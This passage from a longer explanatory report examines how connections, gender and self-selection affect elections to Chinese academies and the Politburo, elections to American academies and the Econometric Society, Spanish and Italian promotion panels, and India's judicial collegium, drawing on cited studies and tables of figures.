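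The hometown advantage is unlikely to come from members knowing more about candidates from home. Members should know more about the science of candidates who shared their university or employer, but those ties gave no reliable advantage.

### An advantage that appeared at the meeting

In the first stage, a hometown tie had no detectable effect, but having at least one paper with 100 or more citations raised a candidate's chance of advancing by 13 percentage points. In the second stage, a tie raised the chance of election by about 16 percentage points, while research records had little or no effect.

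Fisman and colleagues suggest that personal lobbying works better in a closed meeting than in written assessments. But the stages also differed in other ways. The first vote mainly removed weak candidates, so a committee member with a reasonably good favourite could save his influence for the final vote. The results therefore don't show that voting by mail throughout would have ended the favouritism.

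Connected winners had weaker publication records. About 40% of unconnected winners had a paper with at least 100 citations, and connected winners were half as likely to have one. The median h-index (the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers cited at least *h* times each) was 4.5 for connected winners and 10 for unconnected winners. Among nominees, the medians were nearly equal, at 4 and 4.5, so the difference arose during selection.

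Citations are a poor guide to some engineers' work, and 36% of nominees to the engineering academy had an h-index of zero. But this could explain the gap only if committee members found hidden merit mainly in people from their own hometowns.

Among the connected candidates who reached the second stage, those who won had weaker records than the group as a whole. This is odd because someone who only wanted more fellows from their hometown could have backed the strongest of them. Fisman and colleagues speculate that senior scholars feared a more able newcomer might displace them within the hometown network. If so, rivalry limited which candidates benefited from hometown ties, even where ties helped overall.

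Only 13.7% of new fellows had a hometown tie. Fisman and colleagues calculate that removing these ties would have raised the share of new fellows with a highly cited paper by 2.7 percentage points. Other kinds of favouritism, which they could not observe, might have done further damage.

Membership also brings power over money and jobs. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a university dean or president. Each additional fellow at a university was associated with about $9.5 million more in government funding a year, after adjusting for the number of researchers and for lasting differences between universities. Some of that money might have come anyway, since a university that the government increasingly favoured could attract both fellows and funds.

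### Men gained more from ties

Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender-specific favoritism in science*, used a decade of election data from the same academies and found that some ties through hometown, college or employer helped men more than women. In their summary of the research, they report that about 11% of male candidates and 6% of female candidates won election, and that connections raised men's chances but not women's. They attribute most of the gap in election rates to this unequal effect of connections. They also found that women needed better research records to succeed, and that the results held after allowing for the mix of men and women among the selectors.

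Women thus seem to have gained little from sharing a hometown with a committee member, although men benefited. One possible reason is that selectors trusted men more to return a favour. In their summary, Bao and Huang mention Chinese folktales that portray friendships between men as more loyal. Another possible reason is that men from the same town were more likely to know each other, since a shared birthplace shows only that two people might have met through a hometown network. The effect of women's ties is also harder to estimate because fewer women than men stood for election.

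### Reforms to academy elections

Before 2007, candidates with hometown connections were about two-thirds more likely to win than the others, but by 2009 this advantage had disappeared. The 39% figure is an average across the two periods.

In 2007 the academies raised the share of votes a winner needed from half to two-thirds, and two national newspapers began to publish the candidate lists. Fisman and colleagues suspect that the higher threshold made it harder for influential fellows to gather enough votes for their favourites. Because both changes came at once, their separate effects are unclear. Favouritism may also have continued through ties that the study did not measure.

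The academies have since changed their rules again. By 2023 only existing members and academic societies could nominate candidates, according to China Daily's *Guide released for selection of academicians* (2023), so employers could no longer do so directly. The national science association that organises the societies' nominations also banned lobbying, vote-buying and gifts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' election rules now include trial measures against lobbying and a code of conduct for nominees.

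Yang Yiyong (2026) describes further reforms in a Beijing Daily commentary. Each member may nominate one candidate instead of three, and candidates must stay away from academic meetings that their peers attend during the election. The biggest change is blind review by outside experts, which means the academies' own departments no longer dominate the judging of candidates. This fits the earlier finding that ties had no effect on written assessments, but its effect will depend largely on how closely voting members must follow the outside reviews. Yang warns that lobbying could spread from a few academicians to the larger group of reviewers, and that reviewers from a broader field may judge the science less well.

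Xinhua's *China Announces Qualified Candidate List for 2025 Academician Selection* (2025) reported 639 candidates for the science academy and 660 for the engineering academy in the 2025 elections, with at most 100 places in each. *Science, engineering academies add members* (Wang, 2025) reported that the academies elected 144 people in all. Five of the science academy's 73 new members were women. These totals do not show who had ties to the selectors. Even if hometown ties no longer help, the later reforms may not be the cause, because the advantage had disappeared years before them.

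### The penalty in the Politburo

The Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, formally elects the Politburo from among its own members. In practice, it approves a list with only as many names as seats. The process is secret, but specialists widely believe the sitting Politburo draws up the list, which would make the selection a form of co-optation.

Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, examined 2,176 candidacies for Politburo terms beginning between 1956 and 2017. In a simple comparison, 8.0% of the candidates who shared a hometown with a sitting member won a seat, as did 6.8% of the rest. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

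But some towns and universities produce unusually strong candidates. Tsinghua University, China's most prestigious, educated 12% of Politburo members after Mao but 5% of the Central Committee. Its graduates often have a tie to a sitting member, but they might do well without one. Fisman and colleagues again used fixed effects, which give each town or university its own baseline. This let them compare candidates from the same place when it had a sitting member and when it did not.

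An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose one town produces exceptional politicians. When it has no member in the Politburo, 10 of its 50 candidates succeed (20%), and when it has one, 10 of 100 succeed (10%). Other towns never have a member, and 10 of their 250 candidates succeed (4%). Overall, 10% of candidates who share a hometown with a member succeed, compared with 6.7% of those who don't. Sharing a hometown appears to help, even though the first town's success rate was half as high when it had a member.

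In a model with fixed effects and controls for candidates' age, education and posts, a hometown tie lowered the chance of selection by 5.1 percentage points, from a base of 10.3%. A college tie lowered it by 9.3 points, from a base of 11.8%.

This method may mislead because a town often gains a tie when its best candidate is promoted, and those left behind may be weaker. Fisman and colleagues checked this by looking only at first-time candidates, who had not been passed over before. The penalty for having either kind of tie barely changed, from 6.9 points to 6.3, although the penalty for college ties alone fell to 5.0. They accept that the check is not decisive, since a town's best people might also leave the pool at lower levels of the party.

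### Quotas, rivalry and campaigns against factions

A penalty could arise because the party limits how many seats one group may hold, or because other groups combine to stop that group from growing. Some members help choose the next Politburo and then retire, which frees a seat for their group. Under a quota, ties to these members should not count against a candidate. But the penalty was 6.9 points whether the member retired or stayed, which is evidence against quotas.

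Fisman and colleagues instead suggest rivalry within groups: members block newcomers from their own town or college who might challenge their position in that group. They found a penalty of about 7.5 points for ties to junior Politburo members and none for ties to the Standing Committee, the smaller group at the top. This fits that explanation, since junior members are closer in rank to a newcomer and so have more to fear. But Standing Committee members might also dislike candidates with ties to them, and still have enough power to get their own people through.

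The result for retiring members also fits poorly with the rivalry explanation, because someone about to leave no longer has to compete with a newcomer for promotion. He might still want to protect his influence in retirement or an ally who is staying, but the study has no direct evidence of either.

Another possibility is that leaders avoided candidates with ties to show that they opposed factions. Mao wrote against favouring "a fellow townsman, a schoolmate", and the penalty was about 13 points in his time and 4 or 5 points later. This motive would explain why ties to retiring members hurt, but not why ties to the most visible leaders did no harm. Rivalry is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself.

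### Why earlier studies found that connections help

Victor Shih and colleagues (2012), Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2015), and Patrick Francois and colleagues (2016) all found that ties to top leaders helped Chinese officials win promotion. Fisman and colleagues also estimated a benefit from their own data when they used workplace ties and left out the fixed effects. The table gives the estimated change in a candidate's chance of selection, in percentage points.

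| Type of tie | Allowing for candidates' own traits | Also giving each town, college or workplace its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hometown | +0.8 | −5.1 |
| College | +1.1 | −9.3 |
| Workplace | +5.1 | −0.4 |

Workplace ties are especially likely to mislead researchers about whether connections lead to promotion, because leaders send promising officials to important posts. Xi Jinping became party secretary of Shanghai in March 2007 and joined the Standing Committee seven months later. His colleagues there may have helped him, but his superiors probably sent him to Shanghai because they were already considering him for promotion. Hometown ties avoid this problem because leaders do not choose where officials are born.

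Differences in quality between towns or workplaces do not explain away all the earlier evidence. Francois and colleagues tracked connected officials across changes of the party's general secretary, which removes lasting differences between groups. They also studied ties to a leader far above most candidates, who could act as a patron with little to fear from them. The earlier studies also included promotions below the Politburo. Fisman and colleagues found no clear penalty in promotion to full membership of the Central Committee, even with fixed effects.

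### Allies and rivals

The choice of method does not explain why the academies and the Politburo differ, because the advantage in the academies remained when each city had its own baseline. A more likely reason is how a newcomer could help or harm the person choosing. The academies could elect dozens of fellows in each round, so a new fellow from home took little away from a committee member and might return the favour. The Politburo had far fewer seats, and a newcomer from the same town might compete with a sitting member for supporters and the next promotion.

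This is an inference from two bodies that also differ in secrecy, ideology and the power at stake, and neither study observed members' motives. But the comparison suggests that a shared background can mark someone as either an ally or a rival, so members who prefer allies will not always prefer people like themselves.

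## Women's chances in American academies and European promotion panels

In the Chinese academies, hometown ties seem to have helped men more than women. Mostly male bodies may also prefer men in general, including men they have no tie to. The best evidence on this comes from American academies, whose members elect new ones, and from promotion panels in Spain and Italy, where a lottery assigned judges to candidates. American academies probably once held women to a higher standard, but women there are now 3 to 15 times as likely to be elected as men with similar records. In Spain and Italy, adding women to a panel did not reliably help female candidates.

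### Finding the people the academies passed over

Current members of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences nominate and elect new members every year. The lists of nominees are secret, so outsiders cannot compare the winners with the nominees who lost.

In *Gender Differences in Peer Recognition by Economists*, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2021) developed a way to study such elections at the Econometric Society, an association of economists whose Fellows elect new Fellows. They used journals to build a comparison pool of everyone who might have been elected. The same team later applied this method to the two academies in psychology, economics and mathematics, where researchers publish mainly in journals. In the 2010s, women made up 48% of active researchers in psychology, 17% in economics and 11% in mathematics.

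For each field, the team picked the 13 to 16 journals that appeared most often among academy members' most-cited work. They collected the articles those journals had published since 1930 and compiled each author's publications and citations year by year. Authors stayed in the pool for 18 years after their last article. The pool included more than 92% of the people the academies later elected.

The team then estimated how a researcher's chance of election in a given year depended on sex and on past work. In simplified form, the model is

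log(odds of election) = *a* + *bF* + *cR*

where *F* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, *R* is the researcher's record, and *a* changes from year to year. For two people with the same record, the woman's odds are *e*ᵇ times the man's. Only about one researcher in a thousand wins election in a typical year, so this is almost the same as the ratio of their chances. The full model counts publications and citations in each journal separately and allows for the length of a career.

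The table shows women's chance of election as a multiple of the chance of men with similar records, converted from the team's estimates. A dash means the academy elected no women in that field during the period.

| Field and academy | 1960–79 | 1990–99 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Arts and Sciences | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Psychology, Sciences | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Economics, Arts and Sciences | 0.9 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
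| Economics, Sciences | – | 6.1 | 15.6 |
| Mathematics, Arts and Sciences | – | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Sciences | 2.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

The early figures are very uncertain because the academies elected so few women, and all are consistent with equal treatment. The team describes elections in the 1990s as roughly neutral. This is fair for psychology, but in mathematics women were already about five to seven times as likely to be elected as similar men.

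The largest figure, 15.6, is also uncertain. The National Academy of Sciences elected only seven of the women economists in the pool between 2000 and 2019, and the estimate's margin of error runs from about 5 to 48. The team's earlier work, which covered more journals, put the same advantage at about 6.

Even so, the change is visible without a statistical model. Women still make up less than 5% of economists with at least 15 articles in the leading journals, but by about 2020 they were roughly 30% of the economists joining the National Academy of Sciences and 55% of those joining the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The academies had elected mostly men for decades, so the voters in economics must still have been mostly male. If they preferred colleagues of their own sex, something else outweighed that preference.

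### Does an equal record mean equal merit?

Publications and citations may understate the quality of women's work. If journals hold women to a higher standard, or researchers cite a woman's paper less often than an equally good one by a man, then a woman with the same record as a man has probably done better research. Voters who knew this would elect women more often than men with the same record, even without favouring women. Barriers early in a career could have a similar effect, because the women who remained in research would be unusually able.

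The team calculated that, for this handicap to account for women's whole advantage in the 2010s, women's publications and citations would have to rise by 73% in psychology, 104% in economics and 245% in mathematics. Some handicap is plausible, but it is hard to see why it would be more than three times as large in mathematics as in psychology.

A constant handicap cannot explain the change over time either. If women's records in psychology had always understated their work by 73%, recent elections would be fair. But in the 1960s and 1970s, when women had about half the chance of men with equal records, they would have had only about an eighth of the chance of men whose work was equally good, assuming records counted for as much then as now. The dispute over merit therefore bears on how large women's advantage is today, and perhaps on whether they have one, but it does not undermine the finding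 that the academies became much more favourable to women.

Card and colleagues estimate that between 1933 and 1979 women had about a quarter of the chance of men with similar records of being elected by the Econometric Society. The Society elected 3 women in those years, when equal treatment would have produced about 13. In the 2010s women had about two and a half times the chance of similar men, and the Society elected 28 women instead of about 12. Women's advantage in the 2000s was smaller and could have been due to chance. The blog Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Peer Recognition by Economists* (2022) largely accepts the records as a fair measure of merit. It calls the discrimination against women before about 1980 "modest", which is too mild, and describes a large bias towards them since 2005.

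Card and colleagues suggest that Fellows may have come to prefer women because they believe successful women have overcome more obstacles, want to make up for past neglect, or want the share of women among new Fellows to match the share in the profession. The academies' results fit some kind of target, since women's advantage was smallest in psychology, where a body can elect equal numbers of men and women without much preference for either. In economics, women's share of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' new members far exceeded their 17% share of the field, so the academy's members may have been aiming for equal numbers.

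### Who nominates and who votes

The Econometric Society gave Card and colleagues its confidential nomination records, which allowed them to study nomination and election separately. From 1990 to 2019, a candidate had to be nominated by either three Fellows or the Society's nominating committee, and then supported by at least 30% of those voting. In 2015, more than 1,500 economists who were not yet Fellows had published at least three articles in the field's five leading journals. Only 57 of them, less than 4%, were nominated, and 12 were elected.

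In 2012 the Society told its nominating committee to look for highly qualified women. Women's share of the committee's nominees quickly rose from about 5% to over 20%. Their share of the Fellows' own nominees rose too, from 5.6% to 9.7%, but Card and colleagues attribute that increase to a growing supply of qualified women.

A simple identity separates the effect of nominations from the effect of votes:

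women's share of winners = women's share of nominees × (women's success rate ÷ success rate of all nominees)

Women's share of winners rose from 5.6% in 2006–11 (5.7% of nominees × a relative success rate of 0.98) to 19.3% in 2012–19 (12.6% × 1.53). If their relative success in the vote had not changed, their share of winners would have reached only about 12%, so roughly half of the increase came from their larger share of nominations and half from their greater success in the vote.

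The committee also influenced the voting. In 2012–19 it nominated less than a quarter of the candidates, but 51% of its nominees won, compared with about 12% of those nominated by Fellows. Before 2006, the committee's nominees had only a slightly better chance than others with similar records. Their advantage jumped that year, when the Society moved to an online ballot that identified the committee's choices. For several years, a voter could support all of them with a single click.

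Results for economists outside America and Europe also suggest that the ballot mattered. The committee had been nominating more of them since the 1990s, but few won until the ballot showed which candidates the committee had endorsed. Voters faced a long list of names and seem to have welcomed guidance. Candidates whose surnames came early in the alphabet also did better in the vote, although they were no more likely to be nominated. The Society began listing names in random order in 2020.

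Voters can choose only among nominees, so a body whose members vote impartially may still stay uniform if nominators overlook outsiders. A committee can correct this by searching more widely, but the voters can still reject the people it finds. In the Chinese academies, members favoured candidates from their own hometowns in the final round of voting, so better nominations alone would not have removed the favouritism.

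Women also made gains in the two American academies, which had no mandate like the Society's, so the committee was probably not the underlying cause. Card and colleagues think wider changes in the profession affected all three bodies.

Even as the Fellows elected more women, economists who had written a paper with a Fellow were still more likely to be nominated, and those who had written one with a member of the nominating committee were more likely to be nominated by the committee. Of the women who became Fellows between 2006 and 2019, 34% worked at one of the top five American departments, compared with 23% of the men. But nominees from Asia, Australia, Africa and Latin America gained a larger advantage in the vote than women did.

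### Spain's lottery for panel members

Studies of the academies have to adjust for differences between candidates and may miss some. A lottery avoids much of this problem because it makes the choice of selectors independent of the candidates' ability. Between 2002 and 2006, researchers who wanted to become associate or full professors at Spanish public universities had to pass a national examination in their discipline. Once applications had closed, officials drew seven panel members at random from the eligible professors. For full professorships, every panel member already held the rank the candidates wanted, although the panels were not choosing their own future members.

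*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) used these draws to measure how much it helped to know someone on the panel. Candidates for full professorships who faced their own supervisor or a coauthor were three times as likely to succeed as those with no ties to the panel, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit because well-connected researchers also tend to have better records.

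The lottery allowed a fairer comparison. Imagine two candidates who each have one coauthor among 50 eligible professors. Each has the same chance of facing that coauthor, but the draw puts only one of the coauthors on a panel. Over thousands of such cases, any difference in success must come from the panel and not from the candidates. An earlier version of the study, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), covers 967 examinations and more than 31,000 applications, of which about 11% succeeded. It gives these estimates:

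| Candidate's tie to a panel member | Gain in chance of promotion | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor or coauthor | 9 percentage points | 78% |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 percentage points | 35% |
| Contact through a doctoral thesis committee | 2 percentage points | 19% |

Having a supervisor or coauthor on the promotion panel helped a candidate at least as much as being one standard deviation above average in publications, citations, doctoral students and service on thesis committees all at once. Men had more ties to panel members than women did, and gained more from the close ones. Of 832 professors drawn for a panel that would judge their own former student, only 22 resigned.

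### Favouritism or better information?

A supervisor might promote a former student out of loyalty, or because she knows how good the student is. To see which mattered more, Zinovyeva and Bagues followed the successful candidates' research for five years. Those promoted with a supervisor, coauthor or colleague on the panel had weaker records than other successful candidates, both before and after the examination. If the panel members had recognised hidden talent, these candidates' later records should have been better.

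Among candidates promoted to associate professor, those with only a loose tie to a panel member, such as a professor who had once sat on their thesis committee, later produced research about a quarter of a standard deviation better than the others' research. Zinovyeva and Bagues conclude that panel members' bias outweighed their better information about a candidate when the tie was close, but that looser ties may have improved selection.

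Close colleagues may also know about qualities that publications do not show, such as good teaching or a willingness to help others. But in a survey of 1,294 eligible panel members, publications in recognised journals were the most important factor in promotion. Those qualities would have to matter a great deal to justify such a large advantage for weaker researchers.

*Promotion through Connections* (2017) looked for signs of private information and favours in the same Spanish data, without using candidates' later work. Private information can help or hurt a candidate, so it makes decisions about people the panel knows harder to predict from their published records. Favours make those people more likely to succeed. The Spanish decisions showed both patterns.

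Ties can also affect who applies. In *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019) found that researchers were less likely to apply when a colleague, coauthor or supervisor was on the committee, but those who applied were more likely to succeed. One possible reason is that acquaintances warned weaker candidates not to apply. Ignoring this self-selection would have exaggerated the benefit of a tie by 29%. The Spanish estimates avoid the problem because candidates applied before committee members were drawn.

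### Adding women to the panels

If men favour men, women should do better before panels with more women. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, tested this with the Spanish lottery and a similar one that Italy used for its national examinations from 2012 to 2014. Their data covered about 100,000 applications and 8,000 panel members. Around a third of the panels had no women, another third had one, and very few had a female majority.

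In Italy, 38% of men's applications and 35% of women's succeeded; in Spain, the rates were 12% and 11%. In both countries, women were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than men with similar records in the same examination. This could reflect bias or differences in ability not captured in their records.

Having more women on the panel did not reliably close the gap between women's and men's chances. In Italy, each additional woman on a panel of five reduced women's chances relative to men's by about 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. In Spain, an additional woman on a panel of seven made little difference. The results rule out her narrowing the gap by more than about 0.5 points or widening it by more than about 1 point. Panels with more women chose candidates of about the same quality as panels with fewer.

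Italy published every panel member's vote, and these votes help to explain the result. Women on the panels were only 0.7 percentage points more favourable to female candidates than their male colleagues were, a difference that could be due to chance. But each additional woman on a panel lowered a female candidate's chance of getting a man's vote by 1.2 percentage points relative to a male candidate's. Panels usually discussed cases before voting and decided unanimously 86% of the time, so the votes may hide some disagreement.

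Chemistry World's *Study finds female assessors on tenure committees less likely to appoint women* reports that the researchers suspect a "licensing" effect, in which men on an all-male panel may take care not to seem biased, but feel freer to criticise female candidates once a woman is present. They could not test this directly, and the men might instead have reacted against sharing a traditionally male role.

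Women could have benefited from panels with more women because researchers were somewhat more likely to have worked with people of their own sex. But few candidates had a professional tie to anyone on their panel. Bagues and colleagues calculate that, through coauthorship, replacing a man with a woman on an Italian panel would raise female candidates' average chance of success by only 0.005 percentage points. A tie can therefore greatly help the candidate who has it while explaining almost none of the gap between men and women.

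These findings weaken the case for requiring a minimum number of women on every panel, especially as such quotas take up a lot of senior women's time. The Econometric Society instead changed its committee's instructions, and the share of women among the committee's nominees rose within a year. There was also weak evidence that the committee nominated more women when more women sat on it. The Society's experience suggests that a clear instruction to search for women can achieve more than adding a few women to a panel, although the change was not a randomised test.

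Spanish full professorships were an exception. For these posts, each additional woman on the panel improved women's chances relative to men's by about 1.7 percentage points, whereas for associate professorships she reduced them by about 1 point. Examinations for full professorships most resemble a body choosing its own members, and some senior men may have been unwilling to accept women as equals. But Italy's panels showed no such benefit at either rank, and an exception can arise by chance when researchers divide their data in many ways.

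## India's judges choosing judges

India's senior judges choose their own successors and the judges of the courts below them. The Supreme Court gave them this power in 1993 to stop governments from picking sympathetic judges. Critics say the judges now pick people like themselves. The higher courts are unrepresentative, but they were at least as unrepresentative when ministers had the final say, so the effect of self-selection is hard to isolate.

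### How the judges gained control

Under the Constitution of 1950, the President appoints the judges of the Supreme Court and of the High Courts, the highest courts in the states. The President acts on ministers' advice, after "consultation" with the Chief Justice of India. Chandra, Hubbard and Kalantry (2018), in *From Executive Appointment to the Collegium System*, trace how the Supreme Court changed the meaning of consultation. In 1981 it ruled that ministers could overrule the Chief Justice. In 1993 it reversed itself and required them to get the Chief Justice's agreement.

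The Court held that ministers had abused their power and passed over better candidates. It treated judicial independence as part of the Constitution's "basic structure", the principles that Parliament cannot remove even by amendment. In 1958 the Law Commission, an official advisory body, had already blamed some appointments on pressure from the highest levels of government. In 1973 Indira Gandhi's government passed over three senior judges who had ruled against it and made a more junior colleague Chief Justice.

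However, governments made only 7 of the 547 appointments between 1983 and 1993 without the Chief Justice's agreement. They may still have influenced others, since a Chief Justice who expected a refusal could settle for another candidate. But judges evidently had a large say before 1993, so the ruling probably changed practice less than it changed the law.

The 1993 ruling also required the Chief Justice to consult senior colleagues. Since a 1998 ruling, the Chief Justice and the next four judges in seniority have chosen new members of the Supreme Court, while the Chief Justice and the next two have chosen High Court judges. Indians call both groups the collegium. The rulings made seniority the main ground for promotion to the Supreme Court, with exceptions for outstanding merit and for regional and other diversity.

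### The procedure and the government's power to delay

For a High Court appointment, that court's chief justice and two most senior judges propose an advocate or a lower-court judge with at least ten years' experience. The law ministry forwards the proposal to the Supreme Court's collegium, as the Centre for Law & Policy Research's *Response to the Special Rapporteur on the Independence of Judges and Lawyers* (2026) explains. If the collegium approves, the name goes back to the ministry, then to the Prime Minister and the President. Supreme Court appointments start with the collegium. Nobody advertises the posts or holds public hearings.

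The government may return a name, but it must make the appointment if the collegium repeats its recommendation. In January 2018 the collegium recommended K. M. Joseph, who ranked 42nd in seniority among High Court judges, for the Supreme Court as "more deserving and suitable in all respects" than the others. The government objected to his low seniority and to the Court's lack of judges from the most disadvantaged castes and tribes. The collegium repeated its recommendation in July, and Joseph joined the Court.

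Ministers have no deadline, however, so they can in effect veto a candidate by waiting, and they need not give reasons. Some candidates withdraw. The New Indian Express' *25 Collegium recommendations for appointing HC judges pending with govt* (2026) reported that 25 candidates were still waiting in September 2026. *One Missing Judge, Many Missing Communities* (Sheoran, 2026) describes how, a month earlier, the government had appointed nine of the ten advocates whom the collegium had approved together for one High Court.

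The government cleared 96% of the names recommended under Chief Justice B. R. Gavai in 2025, compared with 85% and 76% under his two predecessors. Supreme Court Observer's *The Union Government cleared 96 percent names recommended by CJI Gavai-led Collegium* (2025) suggests that ministers may have wanted to fill vacancies, or that the collegium may have recommended people it expected them to accept. In one case, the collegium openly changed a judge's transfer at the government's request.

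Each member of the collegium can usually block a candidate. For *Unveiling India's Supreme Court Collegium* (2023), Tripathy interviewed 20 former members and worked out who sat on the collegium at each appointment. Chief Justice S. A. Bobde served for more than fifteen months without filling any Supreme Court seats, apparently because his colleagues could not agree. In December 2018 the collegium chose two High Court chief justices for promotion, but one of its members then retired. Within two weeks the new group had dropped both and chosen two other people.

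One of those two, Sanjiv Khanna, later became Chief Justice. Judges reach the collegium and the chief justiceship by seniority, so each appointment affects who will make later ones. The collegium sometimes considers this when choosing judges. In 2025 it recommended a judge from the Calcutta High Court partly because he was in line to become the first Chief Justice from that court since 2013.

### The commission the Court struck down

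In 2014 Parliament amended the Constitution to replace the collegium with a commission of six. Three seats were for the Chief Justice and the two next most senior judges, and one was for the law minister. A committee of the Prime Minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice would choose two "eminent persons" for the remaining seats, at least one of whom had to be a woman or belong to a religious minority or a disadvantaged caste or tribe.

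Any two members could block a candidate. This let two judges stop a government choice, but it also let the law minister and one eminent person stop anyone the judges wanted. In October 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by a majority. It held that Parliament had no power to damage judicial independence, and that the commission would do so by opening appointments to political influence.

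The Court accepted that the collegium had faults and asked the public for suggestions. It recommended stated eligibility criteria, a more transparent process, a permanent secretariat and a way to handle complaints about candidates. But it left the government and the collegium to agree on the details, and three years later they still had not.

### Does independence require self-selection?

Governments often appear before the courts they would like to influence. A High Court judge who hopes for promotion has a reason, for years, to please whoever controls it. Giving judges that control removes the temptation to please ministers. The fear of partisan appointments persists. Thyagarajan reports in *You only appoint judges with your ideology* that in August 2026 the opposition politician and senior advocate Menaka Guruswamy accused the government in Parliament of favouring candidates who shared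 its ideology. If ministers can do this with only the power to delay appointments, they could do more with a vote.

The same reasoning counts against the collegium, because even if the court is independent of the government, an ambitious judge now has to please senior judges instead. In *Upper-caste Hindus dominate India's Supreme Court* (Kapoor 2025), lower-court judges described superiors who used annual performance reports to settle grudges. Former senior judges denied systematic discrimination, though several acknowledged nepotism.

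India's Constituent Assembly considered giving the Chief Justice a veto over judicial appointments and rejected it. Tripathy points out that no other constitutional democracy has reduced the executive to such a passive role in appointments. Elsewhere, judicial independence rests largely on protecting judges after they are appointed. Indian judges also have this protection, since they serve until a fixed retirement age. In 1993 and 2015, the Supreme Court was also ruling on its own power, and nobody outside it could review the result.

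The judges' argument is strong against a return to appointment by ministers but weaker against the commission, where two judges could have blocked a government loyalist. The 2015 ruling is defensible only if judicial independence requires that judges can get their own candidates appointed as well as block bad ones. Ministers might have justified that view if they had used their own power to block candidates to force bargains over each seat. But the commission never made an appointment, so there is no record to judge it by.

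The collegium could publish its criteria and reasons without giving ministers a vote, so the case for secrecy is separate from the case for excluding ministers. Madan Lokur, a former member, told Kapoor that people "have to trust the judges". Confidentiality can spare rejected candidates public embarrassment and let colleagues speak frankly about them, but neither purpose requires keeping the general criteria secret.

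### What the figures show

In May 2025 Chief Justice Khanna published the social background of everyone the collegium had approved for a High Court since November 2022. The News Minute's *Just 15 of 221 HC judges were SC/ST* (2025) reports that 8 of the 221 belonged to the Scheduled Castes, communities that others once treated as untouchable and whose members are often called Dalits. Another 7 belonged to the Scheduled Tribes, which are officially recognised indigenous groups, and 32 to the Other Backward Classes, a broad category of other disadvantaged communities.

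Gavai, a Dalit, succeeded Khanna nine days later and published similar figures at the end of his six-month term. The government keeps its own count, using a form on which candidates have had to state their background since 2018. The law minister gave totals for the 849 High Court judges appointed since then in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, summarised in The Mooknayak's *India's Judiciary Has a Diversity Problem* (2026). The table compares these figures with the 2011 census and with the judges in post just before the 1993 ruling.

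| Group | Number | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | Other Backward Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | – | 16.6% | 8.6% | about 40–50% (estimate) |
| High Court judges in post, March 1993 | 543 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Appointed from 2018 to March 2026 | 849 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| Approved from November 2022 to May 2025 | 221 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Approved under Gavai, May to November 2025 | 93 | 10.8% | 0% | 11.8% |

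Fourteen of the 221 were related to a sitting or former judge, as were 5 of the 93 approved under Gavai. Critics have long complained of "uncle judges", but the Court's definition of a relative covers only parents, siblings and the equivalent in-laws, not uncles, according to The Leaflet's *29 High Court recommendations pending with government* (2025). The Leaflet's *93 of 129 names approved for HC appointments* (2025) notes that Gavai's nephew was approved during his term and did not count as a relative.

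Whether 14 is a large number depends on how many eligible lawyers have a judge in the family. If 1 in 100 do, a collegium that ignored family ties would have approved about two such people, and 14 would be strong evidence that judges' relatives have an advantage. If 1 in 20 do, it would have approved about 11. Even a clear excess would not establish favouritism at the final choice, since judges' relatives may have had better training and better cases from the start of their careers.

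### Self-selection or a narrow profession?

Former Supreme Court judges told Kapoor that the real problem was a shortage of candidates. Caste figures for the whole population cannot show whether they were right. Of the 849 High Court judges appointed since 2018, 33 came from the Scheduled Castes, compared with about 141 if the collegium's appointments had matched the population. But if Scheduled Castes made up only 5% of the people eligible, the expected number would be 42, and chance could explain a result of 33.

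Senior advocates would be a better comparison pool, but there seem to be no official figures on their caste. The pool would also be imperfect, since the courts award the title.

The figures from before 1993 are more informative. Shamshad's *The marginalisation of backward classes in judicial appointments* takes them from a table in the 1993 ruling. All three disadvantaged groups made up a smaller share of judges then than of recent appointees. The comparison is rough, because it sets sitting judges against new appointees and because judges already influenced appointments before 1993. Still, the imbalance existed before the collegium, so the collegium did not create it.

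The Supreme Court has a similar history. In November 2026 Gavai, by then retired, wrote to the President that one community with less than 5% of the population held over 40% of the Court's seats. He did not name the community, but the description fits Brahmins, the highest Hindu caste. A year earlier, Kapoor had counted at least 12 Brahmins among 33 judges. *Why Are SCs, STs, OBCs, Minorities Missing From Collegium Picks?* (Sam, 2026) reports that the letter also cites George Gadbois, who found that the same community held over a third of the seats between 1950 and 1989, when ministers had the final say on appointments.

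But the shortage of candidates does not explain everything. Shamshad quotes a parliamentary committee that found the Supreme Court had no Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe judge in 1998, although well-qualified candidates were available. The committee's job was to promote the welfare of these groups, so it was hardly neutral. The lower courts also reserve posts by caste, which should have widened the supply of experienced judges from disadvantaged groups, and about half of the High Court judges appointed under Gavai came from those courts. More people from these groups have also had time to build legal careers, so a modest rise in their representation since 1993 may still lag behind the growth in qualified candidates.

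The evidence on the pool of candidates is better for women. Of the 593 High Court judges appointed between January 2021 and January 2026, 96 (16%) were women, according to official figures reported by LiveLaw (2026). Chandra and colleagues found that women made up 12% of the lawyers who registered in Uttar Pradesh between 1998 and 2005, and 22% of lawyers in Delhi in the 1990s. Many recent appointees began their careers around then, so women's share of High Court appointments is roughly what one would expect from their share of the profession.

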